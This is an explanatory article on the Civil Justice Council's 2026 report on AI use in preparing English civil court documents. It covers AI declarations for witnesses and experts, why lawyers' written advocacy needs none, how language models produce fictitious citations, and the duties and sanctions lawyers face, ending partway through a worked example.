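# The Civil Justice Council's 2026 decision not to require lawyers to declare AI use in written advocacy

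## The Civil Justice Council, court documents and invented citations

The Civil Justice Council is the statutory body that advises government, judges and rule-makers on civil justice in England and Wales. Civil justice covers disputes over matters such as contracts, debts, injuries and property. On 29 October 2026, the Council published its final report on the use of artificial intelligence (AI) to prepare documents for the civil courts. Much of the debate concerned AI declarations, which are statements to the court about whether or how someone used AI to prepare a document. The Council recommended declarations for witnesses of fact and experts, but not for written advocacy, the documents in which lawyers put a client's case to the court. For written advocacy, it relied on lawyers' existing professional duties.

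The debate arose from a series of cases in which people gave courts fictitious citations, which are references to judgments or other legal sources that do not exist. AI tools had written many of these citations. The High Court dealt with two such cases together in June 2025, in a judgment usually cited as *Ayinde*, while the Council's working group on AI was partway through its work.

### An adviser, not a rule-maker

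Section 6 of the Civil Procedure Act 1997 requires the Lord Chancellor, the government minister responsible for the courts, to maintain the Civil Justice Council as an advisory body. Its members must include judges, lawyers, civil servants who work on court administration, people who know consumer affairs and the lay advice sector, and people who can speak for particular kinds of litigants, such as businesses or employees. The Council keeps the civil justice system under review, advises the Lord Chancellor and the judiciary, and proposes research. It also refers proposals for change to the Lord Chancellor and the Civil Procedure Rule Committee, but it cannot make rules itself.

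Working groups do most of the Civil Justice Council's work. They consult, do research and write reports "for others to take forward", in the words of the Council's *Annual Report 2024*. Much then depends on those others. An earlier group, on how courts should decide whether a party has the mental capacity to conduct a case, addressed its recommendations to the rule committee, the professional regulators, the Ministry of Justice and several other bodies. It also asked the Council to check after a suitable time what progress they had made.

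The Civil Procedure Rule Committee is the most important body for court procedure. It makes the Civil Procedure Rules, which govern practice in the County Court, the High Court and the Civil Division of the Court of Appeal, according to its government web page. Under section 2 of the 1997 Act, *Rule Committee*, the Head of Civil Justice and any deputy are members by right, and the Lord Chief Justice and the Lord Chancellor appoint the others. Before making or amending a rule, the committee must consult the people it considers appropriate and, unless there is good reason not to, hold a meeting. At least eight members must sign the rule before it goes to the Lord Chancellor, who may allow or disallow it.

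Practice directions, which are official supplements to the Rules that set out how they work in practice, are made differently from the Rules themselves. Section 5 of the 1997 Act, *Rules and directions*, lets them deal with matters that the Rules could otherwise cover. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Practice Directions*, the Lord Chief Justice, who heads the judiciary, has the power to make these directions but usually needs the Lord Chancellor's approval.

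The distinction matters for the October report because a new practice direction is central to the Council's recommendations. Carolino (2026), in *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings*, describes a direction "issued by" the rule committee. Legal Futures (2026), in *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"*, describes the committee as drafting it. This fits the statute better, because the committee can write a practice direction but cannot bring it into force by itself. The recommendations alone put no new obligation on anyone who files a document.

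However, the Council, which advises, and the rule committee, which makes the rules, have close ties through their senior judges. Sir Geoffrey Vos chaired the Council when the final report came out. As Master of the Rolls, the senior judge in civil justice, he was also Head of Civil Justice and so had a seat on the rule committee. Sir Colin Birss, who chaired the working group, was Deputy Head of Civil Justice when it began, and Legal Futures described him in October 2026 as the incoming Master of the Rolls. These ties don't oblige the committee to adopt the report, but they make it unlikely that the committee will ignore it.

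### Whose words, and who vouches for them

The working group gave its initial views in the Civil Justice Council's interim report of 17 February 2026, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents*. It defined "court documents" as documents created to be given to the court, which excludes a contract or an old email that a party produces as evidence. The group sorted court documents into four categories, which differ in whose words a document contains and who is responsible for them.

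A statement of case sets out a party's claim or defence. The client supplies the facts, but a legal representative (a regulated lawyer, usually a solicitor or barrister, who acts for a party) normally writes the document and usually signs it. It must also carry a statement of truth, a formal confirmation that its factual contents are true, which the client may sign. Many statements of case should not argue points of law, but the working group noted numerous circumstances in which they can and should, so a statement of case may contain citations.

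Citations are far more common in a skeleton argument, the written outline of the legal argument a party will make at a hearing. The lawyer typically names a judgment for each proposition of law and often quotes from it. The words are the lawyer's own and the document has no statement of truth, so the court relies on the professional obligations of the person whose name is on it. The working group put other briefing documents in the same category, including chronologies, lists of issues and case summaries, even where both sides have agreed the text.

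Solicitors usually prepare witness statements, but the rules call for the witness's own words if practicable, and the witness vouches for the contents. For trials in the Business and Property Courts, which hear commercial and property disputes among others, Practice Direction 57AC also requires a lawyer who helped to prepare the statement to sign a certificate. At the earlier stages of a case, however, lawyers sometimes give witness statements themselves.

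An expert report gives the opinion of a specialist, such as a surveyor or a doctor, who signs a special form of statement of truth and owes distinct duties under the Rules. The Council's interim report cites a Bond Solon survey, published in November 2025, in which 20% of the 525 participating experts had used AI in their role as expert witnesses.

The effect of editing with AI depends on the document. A chatbot that smooths the prose of a skeleton argument is doing what a colleague might have done, and the lawyer still answers for the result. If it smooths a witness statement, it may alter evidence. Local Government Lawyer reported in *Civil Justice Council consultation highlights concerns over use of AI* (2026) that people who responded to the Council's consultation worried AI might reshape or embellish what a witness remembers "in ways that may not be immediately apparent". A fictitious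 citation is easier to detect because anyone can look up the case.

### How a language model produces a case that does not exist

The working group used the common term "hallucination" for realistic-looking case citations, references to legislation or articles, and passages of text that an AI system has made up. Hallucinations result from the way large language models, the programs behind chatbots and most AI drafting tools, generate all text.

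Developers train such a model on a vast amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. When a user types a question, the model calculates the probability of each possible next token, selects one of the more likely ones, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It produces a paragraph of legal argument by doing this several hundred times. It does not check a list of decided cases unless the developer has connected it to a search tool.

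A lawyer might ask for a High Court authority on a landlord who ignored a tenant's complaints about damp. In the training text, answers to such requests nearly always name a case, so the model is likely to produce a case name. Names of housing cases follow a familiar pattern of a surname, a "v", and then a council or housing association. The model fills in that pattern with plausible names.

Since the early 2000s, English courts have given their judgments "neutral" citations, which do not depend on any publisher. The citation for *Ayinde*, [2025] EWHC 1383 (Admin), consists of the year, the abbreviation for the England and Wales High Court, a serial number and the abbreviation for the Administrative Court. A model that has processed thousands of these citations can reproduce the format correctly. But the court assigns the serial number to a particular judgment, so a case that never happened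 has no correct number, and the model can only produce a plausible one.

The model generates the quotation in the same way. Judges write in a recognisable style, and the model can produce a sentence in that style that neatly supports the lawyer's point. Because each token depends on everything before it, the details also tend to agree with one another. For example, an invented Court of Appeal decision is attributed to a Lord Justice and dated after the statute under discussion. Readers normally take such consistency as a sign that a reference is genuine.

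The process often gives the correct result. *Donoghue v Stevenson*, the 1932 case that founded the modern law of negligence, appears so often in legal writing with the same citation that the true continuation is also by far the most probable one. The risk of error is higher with obscure cases, which are also the ones a lawyer is more likely to need help finding. Testing the tool on familiar authorities can therefore give false comfort. Asking a chatbot whether the case it has just supplied is real can do the same, because without a search its "yes" is also predicted text.

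Some bad citations are only partly invented. A model may give a real case the reference of another, or attribute an invented sentence to a genuine judgment. Many legal research products reduce this risk by first searching a collection of judgments and giving the results to the model, so that the case names it uses come from actual documents. The model can still misstate what those documents contain. In the interim report, members of the working group recorded different views on whether AI research software of any kind should concern the Council, even when its results end up in a skeleton argument.

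A law report database, by contrast, holds a record for each judgment, and a search either retrieves the record or fails. Each neutral citation belongs to a single judgment, so searching for an invented one returns either nothing or an unrelated case, such as a tax appeal instead of the supposed housing case. Searching for the parties' names provides a second check. Searching for a distinctive phrase from the quotation can reveal invented words attributed to a real case.

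Free collections may lack judgments that paid services hold, so a lawyer who finds nothing on a free site should look further before concluding that the case is fictitious. According to its annual report, the Council set up a sub-group in January 2024 to compare the National Archives' free Find Case Law service with the commercial platforms. A database also can't establish that a genuine case supports the argument, so somebody has to read the case.

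None of these checks requires knowing whether AI wrote the document. A court could therefore ask for a verification statement that the cited authorities exist and that someone has checked them, without asking for an AI declaration.

### The working group's question

The Council agreed to set up the group at its annual strategy meeting in January 2025, five months before *Ayinde*. Under its terms of reference, published on the Council's project page, *Use of AI in preparing court documents*, the group was to address "whether rules are needed to govern the use of AI by legal representatives" in preparing court documents, including pleadings (also called statements of case), witness statements and expert reports. The page lists six members besides Birss and his deputy chair, the High Court judge Joanna Smith. They include a solicitor, a barrister and one representative each from the Law Society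 and the Bar Council, the professional bodies for solicitors and barristers.

The original terms covered lawyers' part in expert reports but not the experts' own use of AI, and the Council widened them at the group's request. "Rules" here included practice directions, while the group considered guidance to lawyers a matter for their professional bodies. The group also excluded what it called administrative uses, such as spelling correction, transcription and formatting, where the software generates no substantive content. Its scope also excluded judges' use of AI and the deliberate use of AI to put false evidence before a court.

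The most consequential exclusion was of litigants in person, who conduct a case without a lawyer. They too submit fictitious citations, and no professional regulator oversees them. In the interim report the working group called their use of AI a "particularly difficult challenge", partly because the same tools may help people who cannot otherwise get advice, and suggested that the Council consider a separate report. Excluding them left only people whom a regulator can already discipline. This set a fairly high bar for any new rule, which would have to add something to the duties those people already had.

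The interim report offered two options for written advocacy. The first, which it favoured, was to add no further rules, provided that the document named the lawyer taking professional responsibility for it. The second was to require a specific declaration of AI use. The Civil Justice Council's *CJC consultation cover sheet* (2026) put both options to the public, and the consultation closed at midnight on 14 April.

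The working group published an update in July. Local Government Lawyer reported that the group considered the existing professional framework "sufficient" for pleadings, skeleton arguments and similar documents, but was still deciding what to do about witness statements. The final report, published on 29 October, made 15 recommendations, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use* (2026). The group's final position on written advocacy was the same as its position in February.

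## What the final report decided about lawyers' documents

The working group's final report, *Use of AI for the Preparation of Court Documents*, recommended no general requirement for lawyers to declare AI use in statements of case, skeleton arguments or other advocacy documents. If the rule-makers follow the report, a lawyer will be able to draft a skeleton argument with AI and file it without saying so. Local Government Lawyer reported that legal representatives would remain responsible for the accuracy and reliability of these documents under their existing professional obligations.

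The group also rejected a general requirement for lawyers to name the AI tools they had used. In its February interim report, the Civil Justice Council had asked whether every declaration it proposed should identify the tool, and had worried that this might seem to shift responsibility from the lawyer to the software.

According to Carolino, the group also did not recommend requiring parties to seek the court's permission to use AI when preparing material for civil proceedings. The interim report had floated a milder rule, under which a party who wanted to use AI could apply to the court. The group accepted that a party could already do so but thought an express provision "may assist". Such a rule would offer a cautious litigant some certainty, whereas a permission requirement would bar everyone from using AI until a judge agreed. Carolino's account does not make clear whether the group dropped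 the optional application.

The final report rejected only a general requirement to declare AI use, so a judge can still ask about it in a particular case. The judiciary's October 2025 guidance for judges, which the interim report quotes, says that a lawyer who uses AI responsibly has no reason to mention it, "but this is dependent upon context". It adds that judges may sometimes need to remind individual lawyers of their obligations and have them confirm that they independently checked any research or citations from a chatbot. A lawyer who says nothing about AI in a skeleton argument may therefore have to answer questions about it at the hearing.

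### The name on the document

It is not entirely clear whether the final report keeps the February proposal's condition that written advocacy should name the lawyer taking professional responsibility for it.

Legal Futures summarised the February position, including the condition about a name on the document, and wrote that the final report "maintained that position". That cannot be true of everything in the summary, which also covered the proposal that lawyers should make a declaration about witness statements, and the group changed that proposal. Legal Futures then quoted a passage saying that regulation should start with "legal representatives and their professional regulators", which does not mention the condition. Neither Local Government Lawyer nor Carolino mentions it either. The condition probably survives, since nobody reported that the group had abandoned it, but the rule committee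 may or may not make it an express requirement.

For most documents an express requirement would change little, because a lawyer usually signs the statement of case already and a skeleton argument normally carries the advocate's name. It would matter more where software does most of the drafting. The interim report gives the example of Garfield Law, a firm that uses an AI platform to produce simple court documents, including particulars of claim, in which a claimant sets out the case against the defendant. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) required the firm to designate regulated solicitors who remain accountable for meeting professional standards, and a human lawyer oversees every document. If a solicitor's name is on the particulars, the court knows who is responsible for them, even when software drafted them.

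The condition also requires a person's name. In February, the group had wondered whether the firm's name might be enough for witness statements at the earlier stages of a case. For written advocacy, it proposed the name of the legal representative, so that the court would not have to find out who in a large firm did the work.

### The proposed practice direction

The working group wanted no new declaration from lawyers, but in October it asked the Civil Procedure Rule Committee for a practice direction on AI. Part of it would cover lawyers' responsibility for what they file. In February the group had proposed neither new rules nor a practice direction for written advocacy.

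According to Legal Futures, that part should "consolidate and clarify" the court's existing approach to accuracy, verification and responsibility when legal representatives use AI. Lawyers now have to piece this approach together from the professional codes of conduct, the High Court's judgment in *Ayinde* and the guidance for judges. The practice direction should also give guidance on the existing sanctions for misusing AI, but the group did not ask for new ones.

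Restating a duty in a practice direction can still have practical effects, and the wording could matter more to litigators than the absence of a declaration. Under rule 3.4 of the Civil Procedure Rules, a court may strike out a statement of case if a party has failed to comply with a practice direction. If the committee writes that a lawyer must check every cited authority before filing, an opponent who finds a fictitious citation in a statement of case could point to a breach of the court's own procedure as well as the lawyer's professional code. If the committee writes instead that lawyers "should bear in mind" the risk of false citations, the opponent gains much less.

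The word "clarify" also gives the committee some discretion. It could say what counts as checking a case, for example whether somebody must read it or only find it in a database, and who is responsible when a junior lawyer does the research and a senior one signs the document. It might even consider requiring a verification statement, but no published account says that the working group recommended one, and a committee that followed the report closely would have no particular reason to add it.

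### What the functional test asks

The working group wanted the practice direction to take a "functional, risk-based approach". According to Local Government Lawyer, the proposed rules would focus on whether AI had generated or influenced the substantive content of a document, and on the risk this posed to the integrity of the proceedings and the administration of justice. Legal Futures reported that, when explaining the declaration for witnesses, the group stressed that it was concerned with AI's effect on a statement, not with whether someone had used AI or which tool they had chosen.

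A solicitor might record an interview with a witness and use an AI product to transcribe it. If the transcript is accurate, the words are still the witness's own. The solicitor might then use the same product to tidy the transcript, and it might change "I think it was about six" to "at approximately 6 pm", which sounds more certain than the witness was. A rule that applied to particular tools would treat both steps alike, since one product performed them. Under a functional test, only the tidying would raise a difficulty, because it altered the evidence.

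Such a test should also stay useful for longer than a list of products. Word processors, research databases and case-management systems increasingly have AI built in, so a rule that applied to any use of "AI" could soon cover nearly every document. The drawback is that someone has to judge what the software contributed to each document.

The first half of the test is often easy to apply to written advocacy. A chatbot that drafts three pages of a skeleton argument has plainly generated substantive content. The working group still recommended no declaration, so the difference between advocacy and evidence must come from the second half of the test, the risk, and from who can control it. For skeleton arguments, the group relied on the lawyer to control the risk. It was less willing to rely on existing safeguards where AI might have changed what a witness remembered or what an expert concluded.

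The practice direction would also give guidance on particular contexts, including the preparation of witness statements and disclosure, the stage at which each side identifies the relevant documents it holds and lets the other side see them. Lawyers have used software to sort large collections of documents for years, and the High Court approved a form of it in *Pyrrho Investments v MWB* in 2016. In February the working group saw no pressing case for an AI declaration in disclosure lists. It noted that newer tools need people to test and validate them but can run the final search without human involvement. It knew of no dispute over their use that a court had needed to resolve. The guidance on disclosure will depend on a separate working group, which is reviewing Practice Direction 57AD, the disclosure regime for the Business and Property Courts.

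### Witnesses of fact

The final recommendations would require witnesses of fact, who give evidence of what they saw, heard or did, to declare that no AI tool had "generated or influenced" the "substantive content" of their statements. The working group's stated aim, as quoted by Legal Futures, was to ensure that the evidence is "given in their own words".

The witness would confirm what AI had not been used for, rather than describe how they had used it. Someone who had used software to transcribe their statement or correct its spelling could still sign. Carolino notes that the declaration would not prevent the use of any particular tool. But a witness who had asked a chatbot to rewrite their account could not honestly sign, and the published accounts of the report give no alternative wording. The rule committee will have to decide whether the solicitor must retake the statement or the court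 can admit it with an explanation.

Under the February version, the lawyer rather than the witness would have made the declaration, and only for statements to be used at trial. The lawyer would have confirmed that AI had not generated the content, "including by way of altering, embellishing, strengthening, diluting or rephrasing" the evidence. For statements at earlier stages, the group preferred a named lawyer and no declaration, as for written advocacy.

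By the summer the group was less sure that it needed a new safeguard. Reed Smith's *AI believe that the facts stated in this witness statement are true* dates the group's consultation update to 30 June 2026, slightly before the press coverage in July. Legal Futures' *Civil and criminal courts put focus on witnesses' use of AI* (2026) quotes the group as still considering whether statements of truth, disclosure obligations and cross-examination were "sufficient". Four months later the group had decided to add a declaration and ask the witness to make it.

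Asking the witness makes some sense, because a lawyer may not know what a witness did before their first meeting. The same Legal Futures article describes a rape trial at Lewes Crown Court that the judge halted partway through because of material on the phone of the only prosecution witness. The material included a summary of what the witness recalled of the night, followed by questions in the style of a cross-examination and suggested answers. The prosecution appealed, and the Court of Appeal addressed witnesses' use of AI when it considered the case. A solicitor in a civil claim could truthfully certify that the firm had used no AI on a statement without knowing whether the witness had prepared in this way.

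Solicitors usually draft witness statements, and a witness reading the finished document can't tell whether the firm's software suggested a phrase. Formal responsibility has moved to the witness, but the lawyer still has much of the relevant knowledge. To sign the declaration honestly, the witness would need the solicitor to explain how the firm had prepared the draft. The promised guidance on preparing witness statements would be an obvious place to require that explanation.

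Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* reports lawyers' concern that, under this wording, even routine preparation and research could count as AI "influencing" the evidence. Suppose a solicitor asks an AI tool to summarise 2,000 emails, uses the summary to write interview questions, and takes down the witness's answers word for word. The summary affected which subjects came up, so in a loose sense it influenced the statement, but every word came from the witness, which is what the working group said it wanted to protect. The February wording was narrower on this point, because evidence must exist before it can be altered or rephrased. Unless the committee defines "influenced", careful solicitors may hesitate to let their clients sign.

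The declaration would not generally apply to witness statements that lawyers prepare and sign themselves. For example, a solicitor asking for more time to serve a document may make a statement setting out the history of the case. The group recommended no new rules for these statements, except where the lawyer gives evidence as a witness of fact. The exception would presumably cover a solicitor who describes a meeting at which the parties supposedly reached an agreement. The distinction could be hard to apply, because even a procedural history consists of facts, and many such statements also describe events that the other side disputes.

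### Expert witnesses

The working group recommended a different kind of declaration for experts, because they may have legitimate uses for AI. An engineer might use it to analyse sensor readings, or a doctor to search thousands of pages of medical records. The group said experts should disclose AI that has generated or influenced the substantive content of a report, with enough detail for the evidence "to be scrutinised and tested effectively" by the court and the other parties.

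In February the group proposed that experts explain every use of AI, except administrative uses such as transcription, and identify the tools. The final version covers only AI that affected the substance, and naming the tools seems to have become the exception. *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) reports remarks that Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, the group's deputy chair, made at a conference for expert witnesses shortly after publication. She said that the declaration might cover the expert's method and confirm that AI was appropriate for the purpose, and that it would name the tool only "exceptionally".

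It is a little unclear how much AI involvement would trigger the duty. According to So, the rule covers AI that produced or informed "a significant chunk" of a report, which suggests a test of quantity. The phrase "substantive content" more naturally refers to the kind of contribution. The difference could matter in a valuation dispute, where a single figure from an AI model might take up one line of a forty-page report and decide the case.

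A recent family case suggests that using AI can reduce the weight a court gives an expert's evidence. In *Cornwall Council v M & Ors* [2026] EWFC 306, an independent social worker had used Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose AI assistant, to help produce a parenting assessment, assessments of relatives who might care for a child, and a follow-up report. The judge found that AI had influenced a significant part of the work and could not give it considerable weight. Family courts have their own procedural rules, so the civil recommendations would not have applied. But civil judges also decide how much weight to give an expert's opinion, which would be hard without knowing how much of it was the expert's own.

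Smith, a senior judge, used her speech to urge experts to start disclosing AI use now rather than wait for the rule. She said they should also raise any intended use with their instructing solicitors at the outset, even if their instructions do not mention it. Her speech did not create a procedural requirement, but experts who fail to disclose AI use properly could face searching questions in cross-examination. The group has not recommended a matching disclosure by the advocates who cross-examine experts.

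### Who has to act next

Most of the work now falls to the Civil Procedure Rule Committee, which has to decide whether to accept the recommendations and, if it does, draft the practice direction and settle the wording of the two declarations. The declarations may require amendments in several places. The interim report proposed putting the witness declaration in Part 32 of the Rules, which deals with evidence, with a matching rule for statements under Practice Direction 57AC. It would put the expert declaration in Practice Direction 35, which already prescribes the statement of truth that experts sign. The final report also calls for amendments to the 2014 guidance on instructing experts in civil claims.

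The working group said the professional regulators "should explore the possibility" of joint guidance and should make sure that training requirements cover responsible AI use. These regulators include the SRA for solicitors, the Bar Standards Board for barristers, and the Legal Services Board, which oversees the other regulators. A regulator could consider joint guidance, decide against it and still have done what the group asked on guidance, although the group's reliance on professional regulation would then look weaker.

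Work on guidance for litigants in person could lead to changes in the practice direction soon after it appears. The group asked the Council and the rule committee to consider such guidance "as a matter of urgency", and Carolino reports that the committee should then revise the direction as necessary. The committee could wait and cover lawyers and litigants in person together, or publish a text for lawyers first and amend it later.

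By early December 2026, five weeks after publication, there was no public sign that the committee had adopted the practice direction or either declaration. Nor had the regulators announced joint guidance in response to the report. Before the final report came out, the SRA had warned solicitors about AI hallucinations and client confidentiality, according to Family Law's *SRA warns solicitors over AI hallucinations and client confidentiality*. Northern Ireland, which has its own courts and procedural rules, has gone further. Irish Legal News reported that its Lady Chief Justice, Dame Siobhan Keegan, had issued a practice direction on AI for all civil proceedings there. In England and Wales, lawyers who file written advocacy must still rely on the professional codes and the case law.

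## The duties and penalties the Council relied on

The Civil Justice Council relied on lawyers' existing professional duties. Its February interim report cited three rules for barristers and three paragraphs of the solicitors' code, and referred readers to *Ayinde* for the detail. None of the six mentions AI, but they govern what a lawyer tells the court, whatever its source. A lawyer who gives a court false material risks penalties ranging from public criticism by the judge to prison.

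### The rules for barristers

The Bar Standards Board's Handbook contains ten Core Duties and a longer set of rules that supplement them. According to *Part 1*, the Handbook's introduction, both are mandatory, and a barrister who finds no rule for a situation should go back to the Core Duties. The Handbook has no rule on chatbots, but a barrister who uses one still owes a duty to the court (Core Duty 1) and must provide a competent standard of work (Core Duty 7).

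Under rule rC3 of the Bar Standards Board's *Part 2*, the Code of Conduct, a barrister owes the court a duty to act with independence in the interests of justice, and this duty overrides the duty to the client. The Code also forbids advocates to "knowingly or recklessly" mislead the court. Barristers must take reasonable steps to avoid wasting the court's time and to put all relevant decisions and legislation before it, including those that harm their client's case.

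Rule rC6 forbids barristers to make any submission or statement that they know, or have been instructed, is untrue or misleading. Rule rC9 forbids them to knowingly or recklessly mislead anyone, including the opponent. It also forbids them to draft a statement of case or other document containing a contention they do not consider properly arguable.

The Code's guidance defines "recklessly" misleading the court as not caring whether something is true or false. A barrister who carelessly but honestly trusts a fictitious citation has therefore probably not broken the ban on misleading the court. But the same guidance treats an innocent mistake as knowing deception if the barrister later realises the mistake and fails to correct it. The duty to correct it lasts until the case ends.

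Carelessness is mainly a question of competence and personal responsibility. Rule rC20 makes barristers personally responsible for their professional work. The guidance allows them to delegate separate tasks, such as research, to another person who is well equipped to do them, but the barrister remains responsible for the result. The guidance seems to refer to human helpers. In *Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the High Court applied the same principle to software, saying that a lawyer who relies on AI research has the same responsibility as one who relies on a trainee solicitor, a pupil barrister or an internet search.

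### The rules for solicitors

Paragraph 1.4 of the SRA's Code of Conduct for Solicitors bars solicitors from misleading, or attempting to mislead, clients, the court or others. The ban covers omissions as well as acts. It also covers allowing or being complicit in someone else's misleading conduct, including the client's.

Paragraph 1.4 omits the words "knowingly or recklessly", which appear in the barristers' rule and appeared in earlier rules for solicitors. *Bossing the Rules*, an article by the law firm RPC, explains that under the 2007 code a solicitor who inadvertently misled the court had not broken the rule, but on discovering the error had to correct it or, if the client objected, stop acting. Read literally, paragraph 1.4 could make an innocent mistake a breach from the moment it is made. The difference may be small in practice, because the introduction to the current code mentions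 regulatory action only for serious failures and breaches.

Paragraph 2.4 allows solicitors to put forward only arguments that are properly arguable. This rule is of limited use against fictitious citations because a legal point is sometimes arguable without any authority. A lawyer caught with a fictitious citation may reply that the point was sound anyway, as the barrister in *Ayinde* did. The lawyer has still wrongly told the court that a judge has already decided the point, and the rules on misleading the court and on competence deal with that more directly.

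Paragraph 2.7 requires solicitors to tell the court about relevant cases and legislation they know of that are likely to have a material effect on the outcome. Rule rC3 is stricter. It requires barristers to take reasonable steps to put all relevant decisions before the court, which implies looking for them. A fictitious citation does not in itself break either rule, but a lawyer who stops researching once a chatbot has supplied a seemingly ideal authority may miss a genuine case that goes the other way.

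The SRA's code also makes solicitors accountable for work done through people they manage or supervise. They must supervise that work effectively and make sure the people they manage are competent. A partner is therefore still accountable for a draft defence if a trainee pastes a chatbot's answer into it.

None of these rules expressly requires a lawyer to look up every case before citing it, but the High Court said in *Ayinde* that lawyers who use AI for legal research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources before using them in their work, for example to advise a client or address a court. The sources it named were the government's legislation database, the National Archives' collection of judgments, the official Law Reports and the databases of reputable legal publishers. The duty also applies to a lawyer who relies on somebody else's AI research.

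The Civil Justice Council wrote in its interim report that any legal representative would breach existing duties by presenting and relying on a document containing fictitious material. This went further than the High Court, which said only that false citations are "likely" to involve a breach of one or more of the rules. The difference is small, because a lawyer who had looked for the case would have found that it was missing.

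### What the court can do

The High Court listed seven powers: public admonition, a costs order, a wasted costs order, striking out the case, referral to a regulator, contempt proceedings and referral to the police. The list runs roughly from mild to severe, but a regulator's investigation can do more lasting harm to a lawyer than a fine for contempt. A judge can use several powers at once.

Admonition means criticising the lawyer in public, usually by name in a judgment. Lawyers in *Ayinde* argued that this was a punishment in itself and reduced the need for further penalties. The court accepted that public criticism has an effect, but held that admonition alone is unlikely to be enough when someone has put fake material before a court, unless the circumstances are exceptional.

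An ordinary costs order makes one party pay some or all of another's legal costs. Judges can use it to mark their disapproval of how a party ran the case, but the bill normally goes to the client, who may have had no idea what was in the skeleton argument. A wasted costs order makes the lawyer pay personally. Section 51 of the Senior Courts Act 1981 and Practice Direction 46 set the test, which has three parts:

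- The lawyer acted improperly, unreasonably or negligently.
- That conduct caused a party to incur unnecessary costs.
- It is just in all the circumstances to make the order.

Any one of the three kinds of conduct satisfies the first part. In *Ridehalgh v Horsefield* (1994), the leading case, the Court of Appeal read "negligent" in an untechnical way, as a failure to act with the competence reasonably expected of ordinary members of the profession. The second part keeps the order proportionate by limiting it to the wasted costs. Before making an order, the court must give the lawyer a reasonable opportunity to make submissions or attend a hearing.

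In *Ayinde* the High Court agreed that, in principle and subject to any explanation, a lawyer who puts false material before the court, intending the court to treat it as genuine, acts improperly, unreasonably and negligently. An honest but careless lawyer can meet the first part of the test, because every lawyer who cites a case intends the judge to treat it as genuine, including one who mistakenly believes that it is.

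Striking out ends a claim or defence, or removes part of it, without a trial. It is a severe penalty that falls mostly on the client. A judge can strike out particulars of claim that rely on invented cases, but a skeleton argument is not a statement of case, so the more natural response is to disregard the false authority and penalise the lawyer.

A referral sends the matter to the Bar Standards Board or the SRA, which decides whether to investigate and whether to bring disciplinary proceedings. The High Court said a referral is likely to be appropriate whenever a lawyer puts false citations before the court, whether or not AI produced them. Careless lawyers are therefore much more likely to face their regulator than contempt proceedings.

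When choosing between these powers, a judge considers how the false material came before the court, how much time and money the other parties and the court lost because of it, how it affected the case, and what the lawyer did to limit the damage. The judge also considers the need to set and enforce proper standards, and the general aim of dealing with cases justly and at proportionate cost. The factor most within the lawyer's control is whether the court and the other parties received an immediate, full and truthful explanation.

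### Contempt and the criminal law

Contempt of court covers deliberate interference with the administration of justice and carries a maximum prison term of two years. Putting false material before a court can qualify, but the lawyer's state of mind matters much more than for wasted costs. The lawyer must have intended the court to treat the material as genuine, and must have known it was false or lacked an honest belief that it was true. The High Court said explicitly that negligence is not enough.

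Contempt of this kind is much older than AI. In *R v Weisz*, decided in 1951, the court held that it was contempt to try to disguise a claim for a gambling debt, which the law would not enforce, as a claim on an agreed account. Everyone involved in such a scheme knows what it conceals, but a lawyer who has copied an invented case from a chatbot may not realise that anything is wrong. Before finding contempt, the judge must be sure, to the criminal standard of proof, that the lawyer did realise.

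A lawyer who suspects that a citation is invented and files it without checking may have no honest belief that it is genuine. This is very close to the Bar Standards Board's definition of recklessness, so a reckless breach of rule rC3 could also be a contempt, though carelessness alone would be neither reckless nor a contempt.

Part 81 of the Civil Procedure Rules allows the court itself to start contempt proceedings. The government's Law Officers (the Attorney General and the Solicitor General) can also do so, as can anyone with a sufficient interest, such as the opposing party. A judge who thinks that someone may have committed a contempt must consider whether it is right to begin proceedings. A lawyer can therefore meet the threshold for contempt proceedings without facing them, as the barrister in *Ayinde* did.

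The most serious possibility is prosecution for perverting the course of justice, which carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. The offence requires someone to deliberately put false material before the court, intending to interfere with the administration of justice. The High Court expected referrals to the police to be extremely rare. It knew of one barrister who had been jailed for 12 months for the offence, in a case that did not involve AI, after deliberately causing another person to put a fake authority before a court. The barrister was then disbarred in a decision of November 2008.

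### How a Hamid hearing works

The Hamid jurisdiction lets a judge who discovers a fictitious citation hand the investigation of the lawyers to others. A judge in the middle of a housing claim, for example, is not well placed to investigate who wrote what, because the parties would have to wait longer for a decision and perhaps pay for the delay.

The *Hamid* jurisdiction rests on the court's inherent power to regulate its own procedures and enforce the duties that lawyers owe to it. It is named after *R (Hamid) v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, a 2012 case about how solicitors were making urgent, last-minute applications in immigration cases. No statute created the jurisdiction, and the court did not need a new rule to apply it to AI.

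An order by Dame Victoria Sharp in *Alharoun -v- Qatar National Bank; and Ayinde -v- London Borough of Hackney* lists the steps in the two 2025 referrals. On 9 May the judge in each case referred it under the jurisdiction. On 12 May Mr Justice Linden, then the judge responsible for such referrals, passed both to Sharp, who as President of the King's Bench Division heads the part of the High Court that includes the Administrative Court. She and another judge heard the cases together on 23 May and gave judgment on 6 June.

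The lawyers whose conduct is in question file witness statements explaining what happened, and other lawyers can represent them at the hearing. A witness statement carries a statement of truth, so a lawyer who lies in one to excuse a fictitious citation may commit a second and clearer contempt. The court can also invite a barrister's chambers (the group of barristers they practise with) to attend if supervision seems to have been poor.

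The emails between solicitor and barrister are often the best evidence, but they may be privileged, in which case the court cannot require anyone to produce them unless the client gives up that protection. In *Ayinde*, the disclosed emails and notes cleared a paralegal whom an earlier judge had no way to clear.

At the end, the judges consider each person separately. They may find one blameless, refer another to a regulator and decide that a third has met the threshold for contempt. They do not hold a full trial, and where facts remain in dispute they may leave the regulator to establish them. The High Court also warned that at future Hamid hearings it will ask whether heads of chambers and managing partners took practical steps to ensure their lawyers understood their duties when using AI.

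### An invented case, from chatbot to courtroom

Suppose a solicitor acts for a tenant who is suing a landlord over damp. The solicitor asks an AI tool for a High Court authority on ignored complaints, and the tool invents one, including a neutral citation and a helpful quotation. Nobody has done anything wrong yet, because neither code forbids the use of AI for research.

On Tuesday the solicitor emails the case to the tenant's barrister without looking it up. The solicitor has now used AI research in professional work without checking it, which breaches the duty described in *Ayinde* and probably falls short of the required standard of competence. The court hasn't seen the case, so nobody has misled it. If a trainee had sent the email, the supervising solicitor would still be accountable for the trainee's work.

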